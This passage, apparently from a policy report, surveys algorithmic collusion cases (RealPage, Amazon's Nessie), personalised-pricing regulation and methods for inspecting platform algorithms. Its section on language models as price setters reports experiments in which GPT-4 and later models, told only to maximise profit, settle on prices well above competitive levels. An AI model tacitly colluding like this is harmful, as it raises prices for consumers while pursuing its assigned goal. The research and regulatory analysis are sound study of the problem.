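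The researchers also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor, which might have coordinated their prices directly, or different vendors, whose programs may have reached high prices separately. Clark and Ershov recommended that authorities take a census of pricing software to find out. An agency that can legally require companies to provide information could do this in a few months without accusing anyone, and would learn something that years of price data had not revealed.

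### Language models as price setters

A shop can ask a large language model for prices without training it first, which removes one of the main obstacles in the earlier simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each period, each firm's model received the last 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, read its notes from the period before, and chose a price. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or tell it that its competitor was also a computer.

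Researchers ran 21 simulations of 300 periods with each of two instructions. In one, they repeated that the model should not do anything to harm profitability. In the other, they noted that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both instructions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

Models given the first instruction wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars, which suggested a possible reason. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. Replacing the notes with advice to undercut lowered prices by a similar amount. This experiment is better evidence than the notes alone, which might not reflect what determined the price.

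Models had improved greatly since then, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Its average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Its profit gain was (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43, lower than GPT-4's but still well above the competitive level of zero. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

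Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market is much simpler than a real one. It had two sellers with one product each, and no new firm could enter. When they gave each firm a different instruction, prices stayed above the competitive level, but the firm whose model had the advice about undercutting earned more. A real company could notice this and change its instructions, so high prices might not last. But few owners experiment with the wording of a prompt, and most would see nothing wrong with telling a model to protect profitability.

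A regulator would also find it hard to write rules about prompts. In theory, firms that care less about future profits should be more willing to undercut each other today. But when Fish and colleagues told the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly changed, and the models wrote about price wars more often. For now, US prosecutors are putting the responsibility on companies. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

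### RealPage

The largest government case concerned shared pricing software rather than self-taught collusion. With shared pricing software, one vendor's program recommends prices to several competitors. RealPage, a Texas company, sells such programs to owners and managers of large apartment buildings. In October 2022 ProPublica reported on how the programs worked, and renters began suing soon afterwards. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in a federal court in North Carolina on 23 August 2024, and they added six large landlords to the case in January 2025.

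According to the department, landlords who used the software gave RealPage data that they would normally keep from competitors, including the rents tenants actually paid, lease lengths and end dates, and how many flats were empty. RealPage combined this with other landlords' data and recommended a rent for each flat, usually every day. Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but RealPage made it easier to accept one and employed advisers who urged them to accept. The department also alleged that built-in limits in the software favoured raising rents over lowering them.

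A landlord with empty flats normally lowers the rent because she worries that tenants will choose a cheaper building nearby. Advertisements show her competitors' asking rents, but not unadvertised discounts such as a free month. If her software uses the rents they actually charge, and also advises them not to cut, she can leave a few flats empty with much less risk.

The department claimed that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, and that they had also agreed to align their rents by using its software as intended. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software, of which it had about 80%. Much of the evidence came from internal documents. One landlord had described the software's use of other subscribers' private data to suggest rents as "classic price fixing".

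RealPage replied that landlords made their own decisions and that its software often recommended lower rents. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, notes some evidence that pricing algorithms make rents more responsive to market conditions and can lower them in a downturn. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that such software cost tenants in the buildings that used it an average of $70 a month. Both claims could be true, since the software might cut rents faster in a downturn and still keep them higher over the whole cycle.

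### From conversations to inputs

RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from active leases. The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned competitors' prices, and stop surveying landlords for sensitive information. A court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

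These terms are a large change from the poster cases, in which investigators needed messages between sellers. The department had started to change its approach in February 2023, when it withdrew guidance from the 1990s on exchanging information. The guidance was written for health care, but other industries also followed it. It treated surveys run by a third party as normally safe if the data were more than three months old and combined from at least five firms. Doha Mekki, a senior official, argued that modern algorithms could work out a competitor's strategy even from old or combined data. Officials changed their minds because the software could replace direct communication between competitors, so they began to regulate the data it used and how it processed them.

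Rules about inputs are easier to check than a ban on agreements, because a monitor can look up which data a model used, while landlords who coordinate through software may never talk to each other. But year-old data can still be used to estimate current rents. If a flat was let for $1,900 a year ago and public listings show that local rents have risen 4% since, anyone can estimate its current rent at $1,976. A model can also learn from old data how many tenants leave after a rent increase, which stays useful for years. The ban on models of areas smaller than a state probably does more to prevent coordination than the twelve-month rule, since apartment buildings compete with their neighbours.

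Like the airline fare settlement, the agreement left open whether the conduct was illegal. The settlements in the renters' class actions against RealPage and about 50 landlords also left that question open. A federal court in Tennessee approved those settlements, worth nearly $360 million, in October 2026, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The White House economists estimated that the software cost tenants $3.8 billion in 2023 alone, though their estimate was not limited to the renters in the class.

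States are still pursuing RealPage, which argued that its federal settlement had made their claims in North Carolina pointless. The states asked the judge to reject that argument (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Willow Bridge, one of the landlords that the Justice Department added to the case in 2025, has settled (Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). The District of Columbia sued RealPage and a group of landlords in its own courts in 2023, but the judge has cancelled the jury trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

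### Why courts disagree

In December 2023 Waverly Crenshaw, the federal judge in charge of the renters' suits in Tennessee, refused to dismiss the main ones. Each landlord had allegedly given RealPage its private data knowing that competitors were doing the same, and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents to all of them. Crenshaw found this enough to suggest an agreement among the landlords. But he did not treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, so the renters would have had to prove that its harm to competition outweighed any benefits. A year later Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, went further in a case about Yardi, another vendor of rent software. He held that the kind of arrangement alleged in that case would be automatically illegal, like an ordinary cartel.

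The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled the other way in *Gibson v. Cendyn* in August 2025. Hotel guests had sued several Las Vegas Strip hotels and the vendor of their pricing software in January 2023. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped the argument that the hotels had agreed with one another, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with the vendor, taken together, restrained competition for hotel rooms. The judges disagreed, because the licences did not require the hotels to share confidential data with one another or accept the recommended prices, and choosing the same supplier as a competitor is not illegal, even if everyone then charges more.

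The courts disagree less than the results suggest. In the RealPage case, the landlords allegedly pooled private data, from which the judge could infer an agreement. The Las Vegas guests had dropped that sort of claim, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide it. *Gibson* therefore helps a vendor that uses only public prices and each client's own data, but not one that pools private data.

The outcome may then depend on what the code does. A California state judge ruled for Yardi in a separate case in October 2024, after evidence about its source code indicated that the program did not use one landlord's confidential data to price another's flats.

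### New laws in California and New York

California was one of two states that changed their laws in October 2025. Its Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law covers public as well as private data and is not limited to housing. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was probably illegal already. It also bans coercing someone into adopting the recommended price. A vendor that punished shops for rejecting its recommendations could therefore break the law even if the shops had no agreement among themselves.

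California also made it easier to start a case. In federal court, people who allege price fixing must describe facts that point to an agreement rather than to firms independently doing the same thing. They usually have to do this before they can demand the internal documents that would contain the evidence. Under the new law, a complaint in a California court does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More weak cases may survive as a result, but renters will no longer need to know how a secret pricing program works before they can demand documents about it.

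New York has made an illegal agreement easier to prove, but only for rented homes. Since December 2025 it has banned software that collects rents, vacancies or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses them with an algorithm and recommends rents or lease terms. If a landlord sets rents on this software's advice, knowingly or with reckless disregard, the law treats that landlord as having made an illegal agreement with the others. Prosecutors do not have to show that the landlords communicated or that the data were private. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the ban restricted its freedom of speech.

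Neither law deals well with the programs in the simulations. Two shops whose separate programs track each other's public prices do not share an algorithm. If both shops ask the same language model for pricing advice, they might be using a common pricing algorithm under California's definition, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

### Project Nessie

The FTC has tried to reach this kind of conduct through a different law. Its 2023 suit against Amazon, besides the claims about Prime, included one about an algorithm code-named Project Nessie, which the FTC alleged predicted where other online shops would follow if Amazon raised a price. For example, Amazon and a competitor might both sell a kettle for $20, with the competitor's software copying Amazon's prices. Amazon raises its price to $22, keeps it there if the competitor follows, and returns to $20 if not. The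 airlines had tested price rises similarly, but they announced theirs in advance and so risked no sales, while Amazon could lose some until the competitor responded.

The FTC alleged that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion. It also alleged that Amazon switched the tool off during its Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when customers and journalists were paying more attention to prices, and on again afterwards. Amazon replied that the FTC had mischaracterised Nessie, which it said was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. The company stopped using the tool in 2019 and said this was because it did not work as intended.

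An outsider tracking the kettle would have seen its price rise at two shops together, which often happens for innocent reasons. The FTC could make its claim because it had obtained Amazon's internal records. It relies on the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, which can cover a company acting alone, as can the similar power over airlines. It does not allege that Amazon agreed on prices with anyone.

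In 2024 the judge let the claim proceed, and he later set a trial without a jury for February 2027. The FTC lost a similar case in 1984, when an appeals court in New York overturned its order against Du Pont and Ethyl, two makers of petrol additives. The FTC had argued that the companies' separate pricing practices made it easier for the industry to charge similar prices. The court held that, without an agreement, the FTC had to show at least that a company meant to harm competition or had no legitimate business reason for its conduct. The judge in the Amazon case sits in Seattle, so he does not have to follow that ruling. If he does, the FTC will need to show that Amazon's explanation is not the real one, and the seasonal switching may be its best evidence.

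## Personalised prices, 2018 to 2026

In personalised pricing, a company's software uses data about each customer to set the price that customer sees, so two people can pay different amounts for the same thing at the same moment. No general US law forbids this. Customers can hardly complain about it, because each sees only their own price.

### How data about a person becomes a price

A retailer or its software vendor can use code on a web page to record what a visitor clicks, how far she scrolls and what she leaves in her basket. The software links these records to a cookie or an email address, and can add loyalty card purchases and data from brokers. It then sorts shoppers into groups or estimates how sensitive each one is to price.

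Suppose a coffee machine costs a shop $60. Its pricing software predicts that Ann, who sorts products by price, has a 50% chance of buying it at $80 and a 20% chance at $100. Ben, who always picks express delivery, has a 60% chance at $80 and a 50% chance at $100. The shop's expected profit is the chance of a sale times the profit if it sells. For Ann, that is 0.5 × $20 = $10 at $80 and 0.2 × $40 = $8 at $100, so she sees $80. For Ben, the expected profits are $12 and $20, so he sees $100.

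If the shop had to charge both the same price, it would expect to earn $22 at $80 and $28 at $100, so it would choose $100. Personalisation then helps Ann and costs Ben nothing. But if the shop has five customers like Ann for every one like Ben, its best single price is $80, which earns $62 compared with $60 at $100, and personalisation only raises Ben's price.

Personalised prices may help or harm consumers in real markets. In a 2023 paper, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at an online recruitment company to work out personalised prices for its customers. These prices raised expected profit by 19% over the most profitable single price. Customers as a whole were worse off, although more than 60% of them benefited.

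Personalised prices differ from student discounts, where the shop announces the rule and anyone can see who qualifies. They also differ from prices that move with demand, such as taxi app fares that rise in the rain, because those are the same for everyone taking the same trip at the same moment.

Some practices are harder to classify. The FTC (2025) staff's first findings on the subject include invented examples. In one, a pharmacy lists the same price for everyone but sends discount codes only to occasional customers, because its software expects the regulars to buy anyway. In another, a shop shows new parents its more expensive baby thermometers first. Each thermometer costs the same for every customer, so an investigator comparing prices would find no difference.

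### Early searches and the EU's disclosure duty

In a 2018 paper on pricing algorithms, Britain's CMA reported little evidence that companies were setting personalised prices. A study for the European Commission that year used mystery shoppers to test 160 websites in eight countries, including Britain. About 61% of the sites changed the order of products to suit the shopper. Prices for identical products differed in only about 6% of comparisons, typically by less than 2%.

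These results are some evidence that personalised pricing was rare on public websites. They are weaker evidence about discounts sent by email or through an app. Mystery shoppers also usually lack the years of purchase history that would make it worthwhile for a firm to set individual prices for them.

An EU directive that was adopted in 2019 and has applied since May 2022 requires online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. Sellers don't have to say which data they used or whether the price is higher than other people's. To catch a seller that says nothing, an authority first has to find out that the price was personalised.

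### The FTC's study of pricing vendors

The FTC sought information about personalised pricing from the companies that sell the software. In July 2024 the commissioners voted unanimously to send 6(b) orders to eight firms, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and the consultancy McKinsey. The firms had to describe their products and data sources, list their clients and hand over contracts, all information that shoppers could not have supplied.

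On 17 January 2025 the FTC published its staff's first findings, based on documents from six of the firms. The six together had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops, car rental companies and online casinos. Several firms said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several said their tools raised margins, the gap between a product's price and its cost, by 1–4%.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices", but the published evidence does not establish this. Some of the tools set one price for a whole group of stores, and some clients sold only to other businesses, so it is unclear how many of the 250 clients personalised their prices. The gains were the vendors' own figures, and a margin can rise because costs fall. Some firms denied that their tools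 were meant for individual prices. Every example was hypothetical, because the agency may publish what it learns from 6(b) orders only in a form that protects companies' secrets. The staff had not yet determined how the tools affected the prices people paid.

The commissioners had voted 3–2 to publish. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected that the agency was rushing to issue a press release before President Trump took office (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He had supported the study, but he wanted a complete report of facts instead of "initial observations" and hypothetical examples. He also warned that companies might cooperate less if they expected the agency to publish damaging material before hearing them out.

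Ferguson's criticism of the examples was fair, since readers could easily mistake a possible use of a tool for a real one. But he became chairman three days later, and the FTC did not publish the full report he had asked for. The agency had invited the public to describe its experiences until 17 April, but under Ferguson it stopped taking comments within a week, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). In May 2026 the National Consumers League (2026) and other groups asked the FTC to release the full results. That August, the FTC's list of reports still showed only the 2024 orders, and no final report seems to have appeared since.

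The FTC used its power well in 2024 by getting documents about a practice that hardly anyone could have reported. But under the FTC Act, the commissioners decide what to publish and when. Without the early release, the public would probably have learned almost nothing from the study.

### Instacart's price tests

In the best-known American case, Consumer Reports and two campaigning organisations, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, organised 437 volunteers in September 2025 to check prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery app, in four cities. The volunteers recorded the prices of the same items from the same shop at the same time, so that ordinary price changes over the day could not explain any differences.

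About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, DC, cost from $3.99 to $4.79, depending on the shopper. The largest price gaps were about 23%, and the total for an identical basket varied by about 7% on average.

Instacart replied that retailers were running randomised tests, using software Instacart had acquired in 2022, and that the tests did not use personal data. The volunteers' results could not confirm this, because outside testing seldom shows why two prices differ. To find out, an agency would need the records of how the software assigned prices. Reuters reported in December that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand. On 22 December, about two weeks after the results came out, Instacart announced that it was ending all such tests. That month it also agreed to refund customers $60 million in a separate FTC case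 over its advertising and subscriptions.

Publicity ended Instacart's price tests before any agency had shown that they were illegal. The tests expose a gap in rules about personalised prices. If Instacart is right that the tests did not use personal data, a rule that covers only prices based on such data would not protect a customer who paid 80 cents more for eggs, though she had as much reason to feel misled as someone whose data had raised the price.

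### The FTC's August 2026 proposal

In April 2026 Ferguson told Congress that the FTC was looking into whether personalised pricing was happening and whether it was unfair or deceptive (Hughes, 2026, *Personalized pricing a ‘top priority,’ US FTC commissioners tell Congress*). On 19 August he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted to seek comments on a draft policy, the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026).

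The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. It would act against sellers that hide personalised pricing where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. A seller would have to disclose clearly that the price is personalised, on what basis, and with what types of data. Describing a price as "specially selected" would probably not be enough. A seller could comply by saying that it had estimated the customer's willingness to pay from purchases made through the same account, if that was the whole truth.

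The FTC's deception argument is that shoppers assume a price on a shelf or product page is the same for everyone, so a seller that personalises it without telling them misleads them. This matters because a shopper who knew could have used a private browsing window, gone to another shop or bought nothing. A seller may also deceive shoppers about the reason for a price, for instance if they think they are getting a loyalty discount when the seller has raised the price because of their income.

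The FTC must meet a three-part statutory test to call the practice unfair. It treats the extra money customers pay as a substantial injury. Customers cannot reasonably avoid that injury if they don't know about it. Any benefits of personalised pricing do not depend on secrecy, so they cannot justify hiding it. The agency points to credit law, which requires lenders to tell people when they charge them more because of a credit report, giving them a chance to correct mistakes in it.

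In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a hotel charges a guest more because data suggest she is travelling to a funeral. In another, a shop raises the price of a security camera for someone whom court records identify as a recent crime victim.

The deception argument depends on customers expecting a uniform price, and the FTC accepts that they don't expect one for insurance or credit. If enough shops personalise their prices, people may stop expecting uniform prices for groceries too, which would weaken the argument. The unfairness argument should be less affected, because a customer who suspects that prices vary still cannot avoid a particular increase she doesn't know about.

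The statement would also not be binding, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a seller broke existing law. A disclosure is useful only if it is true, and to check one, investigators would have to compare it with the seller's code and data.

### Critics on both sides

EPIC and other consumer groups want the FTC to treat personalised pricing itself as unfair. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for limits on harmful uses of data as well as disclosure. In one of the FTC's own examples, which supports their case, a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to hospital because data suggest a life-threatening emergency. An honest notice would do little for that passenger. The FTC declined to say whether fully disclosed personalised pricing could still be unfair.

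Ars Technica's *Personalized pricing is “abhorrent,” but FTC limits may increase costs, critics say* (2026) reports critics' fears that restrictions could end discounts people rely on or raise prices. *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, calls the FTC's guidance "one-size-fits-all" but describes guidance without legal force as preferable to the regulation the FTC had considered in April.

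The worry about discounts is reasonable. If the shop dropped personalised prices to avoid an embarrassing notice, Ann might have to pay $100. But the proposal would let the shop keep her discount if it explained how it had set the price, and some of its other customers might be better off with a single price. Nineteen months after publishing its staff's first findings from the vendors' documents, the FTC conceded that nobody knows much about how common personalised pricing is or how it affects consumers.

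### New York, Maryland and the bans that followed

Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers that set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. A retailers' association sued, arguing that the label violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

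Maryland has gone further, though for a narrower range of goods. Its ban on certain personalised grocery prices, the first by any state to take effect, began on 1 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Maryland’s Personalized Pricing Ban Marks Shift From Disclosure to Prohibition* (2026).

New York's approach covers far more of what people buy than Maryland's ban, and each label is useful evidence that a seller personalises prices. But shoppers cannot tell from the label whether their price is high or low, and the label seems to fall short of the FTC's proposal because it omits the types of data used and the basis for the price. Maryland's ban protects people who have no other shop to go to or no time to read labels.

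Legislators have since moved towards bans. New Jersey's governor signed one in July, along with a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). New York's legislature has passed a ban covering certain products and sent it to the governor (Law360, *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*). On 12 November New York City's council voted 44–5 for a ban with some exceptions, which would take effect a year after becoming law (*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill*, 2026). As of mid-November, the mayor had not yet signed it.

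### A second study

On 28 October 2026 the FTC issued new 6(b) orders, this time to companies that deal with customers directly: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target (Smalley 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The agency also wants to know whether ride-hailing and delivery companies use personal data to find the lowest pay that each worker will accept.

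These companies are better placed to answer the question that the first study left open. A software vendor may not know what its client finally charged, but an airline can compare what two passengers paid for similar seats on the same flight. The companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to reply (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*), so most answers are due around mid-December. Ferguson, who now controls the study and the timing of its release, will have to decide whether to publish early findings, which he opposed in 2025, or wait for a complete report, which the first study has apparently never produced.

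## Inspection methods and the laws that give access, 2021 to 2026

Agencies have several ways to check a company's claims about its software, including claims about how it personalises prices. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021), the paper on algorithmic harms from its technical unit, divides these methods into testing from outside the company and methods that need access from inside it. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) compared similar methods for online safety regulators. The institute, a British research body, warned that inspectors would need interviews and internal documents as well as technical tests.

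Suppose a hotel booking site says it ranks hotels by how well they suit each customer. Its program gives every hotel a match score out of 100. For logged-in customers who usually book quickly, it adds two points for each percentage point of commission the hotel pays. Hotel A has a match score of 80 and pays 10%, while Hotel B has a match score of 72 and pays 18%. Most people see A above B. For quick bookers, A gets 80 + 20 = 100 and B gets 72 + 36 = 108, so B comes first. The commission rates are in private contracts.

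### Testing from outside

The simplest method is to survey customers about their experience. This is fairly cheap and can suggest what to investigate, but people forget details and cannot report what they never noticed, so someone who booked Hotel B would probably say it was fine.

Scraping means using a program to visit a site's pages and record what they show. It can collect thousands of rankings and reveal patterns, such as one chain often coming first, but it cannot show why. One study of freelance marketplaces could not obtain workers' locations, so differences in ranking by race might partly have reflected customers' preference for someone nearby. An agency needs a different scraper for each site, and a small redesign can break it. Goanta and Spanakis point out in *Discussing The Legitimacy of Digital Market Surveillance* (2022) that someone also has to turn the law into instructions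 a program can follow. A scraper that isn't logged in would get the ordinary ranking and miss the hotel site's trick.

Some companies offer an application programming interface (API), through which other programs can request data directly. This is easier than scraping, but the company decides what the API provides, and its results may differ from what customers see. Researchers studying Uber's surge pricing in 2015 avoided that problem by imitating the app, which let them send their own queries and record the full replies.

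To find out whether a site treats people differently, inspectors can simulate users. They might open three accounts on a hotel site, spend weeks giving two of them the same history of quick bookings, and then search from all three for the same city and dates at the same moment. The two matching accounts show how much the results vary by chance. If the top ten results differ in one place between the matching accounts and in five places between accounts with different histories, booking history probably affects the ranking. Repeating the test with more accounts would make this more certain.

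Simulated users would catch the hotel site only if inspectors thought to vary how fast the users book. Inspectors would then know that the site treats quick bookers differently, but would need the hotels' commission rates to work out how. Building histories for simulated users takes time, and these users, like mystery shoppers, lack a real customer's years of data.

Volunteers, like those who tested Instacart's grocery prices, have real histories. A few hundred of them comparing hotel rankings would probably notice differences, including some that no inspector had thought to test for. But volunteers differ from one another in many ways at once, so it would be hard to tell that booking speed caused the differences in ranking. They are also hard to recruit, and by 2021 researchers had made the automated version work on desktop computers but not on phones.

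### Documents, interviews and company records

The CMA says inspectors who can demand information should start with the company's documents, including the system's objectives and design, the measures the company uses to judge it, and any internal audits. Reading these and interviewing staff takes few resources compared with technical work and shows inspectors where to look. They could learn most of the hotel site's scheme from a slide about raising commission from quick bookers. But documents go out of date, and even engineers at large companies rarely understand every part of a system.

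Logs record what the system did for real customers. With the hotel site's logs and contracts, an analyst could compare hotels with similar match scores and see whether those paying more commission ranked higher for quick bookers. But logs are large and full of personal data, and a company may delete them before anyone asks for them.

Internal experiments are often better evidence, because web companies constantly test changes on randomly chosen users. The hotel site would probably have tried its commission bonus on half of its quick bookers before adopting it. If that half paid £94 a night on average and the other half paid £88, the agency would know that the bonus cost customers about £6 a night, without running its own test. But the company chose what to test and measure, and it may have recorded only its own income. The agency may also not ask for an experiment it does not know about.

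### Reading and running the code

Code review shows what the designers told a system to do. Experts in the Trivago case used it to explain the company's ranking program to the court, and reviewers of a DNA analysis program found an undisclosed function that dropped data and could wrongly link people to a sample. In the hotel site's code, a line adding two points per percentage point of commission would be nearly conclusive evidence that the designers meant to favor hotels that pay higher commissions.

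The site could instead train a machine learning model to earn as much as possible from each search. The model might learn that people who book quickly accept whatever comes first, and rank high-commission hotels first for them. The code wouldn't mention these customers, so a reviewer would find the objective but not its consequences. The CMA called manual review extremely challenging for complex software. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought inspectors might learn about as much from interviewing the engineers. It suggested asking companies for a plain-English account of each step, but inspectors still need the code to check that the account is accurate. Code review also takes up scarce specialists' time and risks leaking trade secrets.

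Running the code on the regulator's own inputs is generally much more powerful. Inspectors could take 10,000 past searches by quick bookers, run the hotel site's program on them, then set every hotel's commission to 12% and run it again. Hotel A would score 104 and Hotel B 96, so A would move back to the top. Since only the commission changed, it must have caused the difference. The test works just as well on a machine learning model. However, the company's engineers must provide a working copy with the right data, and inspectors must check that it matches the live version. A rerun also cannot show how customers would respond to a different ranking.

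Measuring how the bonus affects what quick bookers book takes a live trial, in which the site would remove the bonus for a random 2% of them for a month and compare their bookings with the others'. The CMA thought such trials might be the most effective way to find harm in many systems. They are slow and affect real customers, and only the company can run them. The CMA conceded that inspections from inside a company would depend heavily on its willingness to help unless regulators had the legal power to compel it.

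### The EU's access powers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gave the European Commission such powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the strictest duties have applied to the first of these services since August 2023. Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations (Article 27) and label advertisements (Article 26). According to *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), the labelling duty also covers sponsored links. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In October 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Booking.com had, among other things, failed to label listings that hotels had paid to boost.

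Article 67 lets the Commission demand information, and it has used this power often. In 2026 it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, relying partly on the company's risk reports and its answers to two requests for information. Article 68 lets the Commission conduct interviews. When it provisionally found TikTok's design addictive in 2026, it cited internal data and documents, the company's answers, scientific research and interviews with outside experts, as quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*.

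Article 69 allows inspections in which officials can enter a company's premises, require explanations of its algorithms and question key staff, according to Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*. Draft rules described in Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* would let companies correct the answers their staff gave. The Commission does not appear to have announced any inspection under this article.

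Article 72 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order access to databases and algorithms, require explanations of them, and bring in outside experts. In January 2025 the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system, preserve records of any changes to it until the end of the year, and give officials access to some of its commercial APIs. But the first fine under the act, €120 million against X that December, was for problems outsiders could largely see for themselves, including misleading blue check marks and a poor archive of advertisements.

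A company's explanations also need checking. Research cited in *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

Article 40 also lets researchers request public data from platforms, and since 29 October 2025 researchers approved by national regulators have been able to seek internal data too. By late 2026 those regulators had received 77 applications, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That is a modest number for the whole EU, and it counts applications, not access granted. Companies have also resisted the older right to public data. The fine against X was partly for refusing it, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a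 preliminary finding that both companies make access too difficult.

### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission needed specialists to use these powers, and in April 2023 it opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT). The centre is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and works with the department that enforces the Digital Services Act. According to ECAT, it inspects algorithmic systems, runs technical tests on them and advises on how to give regulators and researchers access to data. IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023) reported that it also analyses the risk reports that platforms submit.

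Its researchers have published their own guide to methods, *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025), which reviews how outside researchers design such studies. According to Solarova and colleagues, the review found that most of these researchers still depend on indirect testing because they cannot see inside the platforms.

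ECAT's contribution to cases is hard to judge. The Commission's summary of its evidence against TikTok does not mention the centre, and ECAT's published news is mostly about workshops, conferences and research. Its case work is probably confidential, but nobody has yet described it in as much detail as Hunt described the CMA's unit.

### What the yearly audits checked

The act also requires large platforms to pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year (Article 37). Before the first audits, *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) warned of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate.

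Solarova and colleagues examined four first-year audit reports, covering August 2023 to June 2024, to compare how the auditors checked three duties that depend on algorithms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

The first was to let users change how the platform chooses content for them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, it reported only that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it could not assess every change to the system.

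The second was the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. EY said it had confirmed that YouTube could distinguish minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no method or error rate. For Meta's two platforms, EY accepted a user's stated age as enough for reasonable certainty, which does not protect children who lie about their age.

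The third is a ban on targeting people by sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. EY checked that YouTube did not offer advertisers these categories, and noted that Meta's advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks would show whether the software reached people in these categories in another way. As the Meta housing case showed, a delivery system can skew an advertisement's audience even when the advertiser does not.

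The auditors followed an international standard derived from financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect records, question managers and check controls at particular moments. That works reasonably well for an approval process that seldom changes. On the hotel site, such an auditor might confirm that customers could sort by price and that the terms mentioned commission, but miss the bonus for quick bookers.

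KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted it could not check something, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones on equally little published evidence. This adds to the independence problem PwC had at Facebook, because a company is unlikely to choose the auditor that admits more gaps.

The researchers covered only three duties in the first year of a new system, and they read only the public versions, so confidential annexes may describe better tests. They also recommend simulated users, a method they work on themselves. Still, later events support some of their doubts. In May 2026 Ireland's regulator began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram users could easily choose how the platforms recommend content. EY had accepted that they could. The investigation has not concluded, and the platforms may have changed since the audit.

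### Britain's power to order a test

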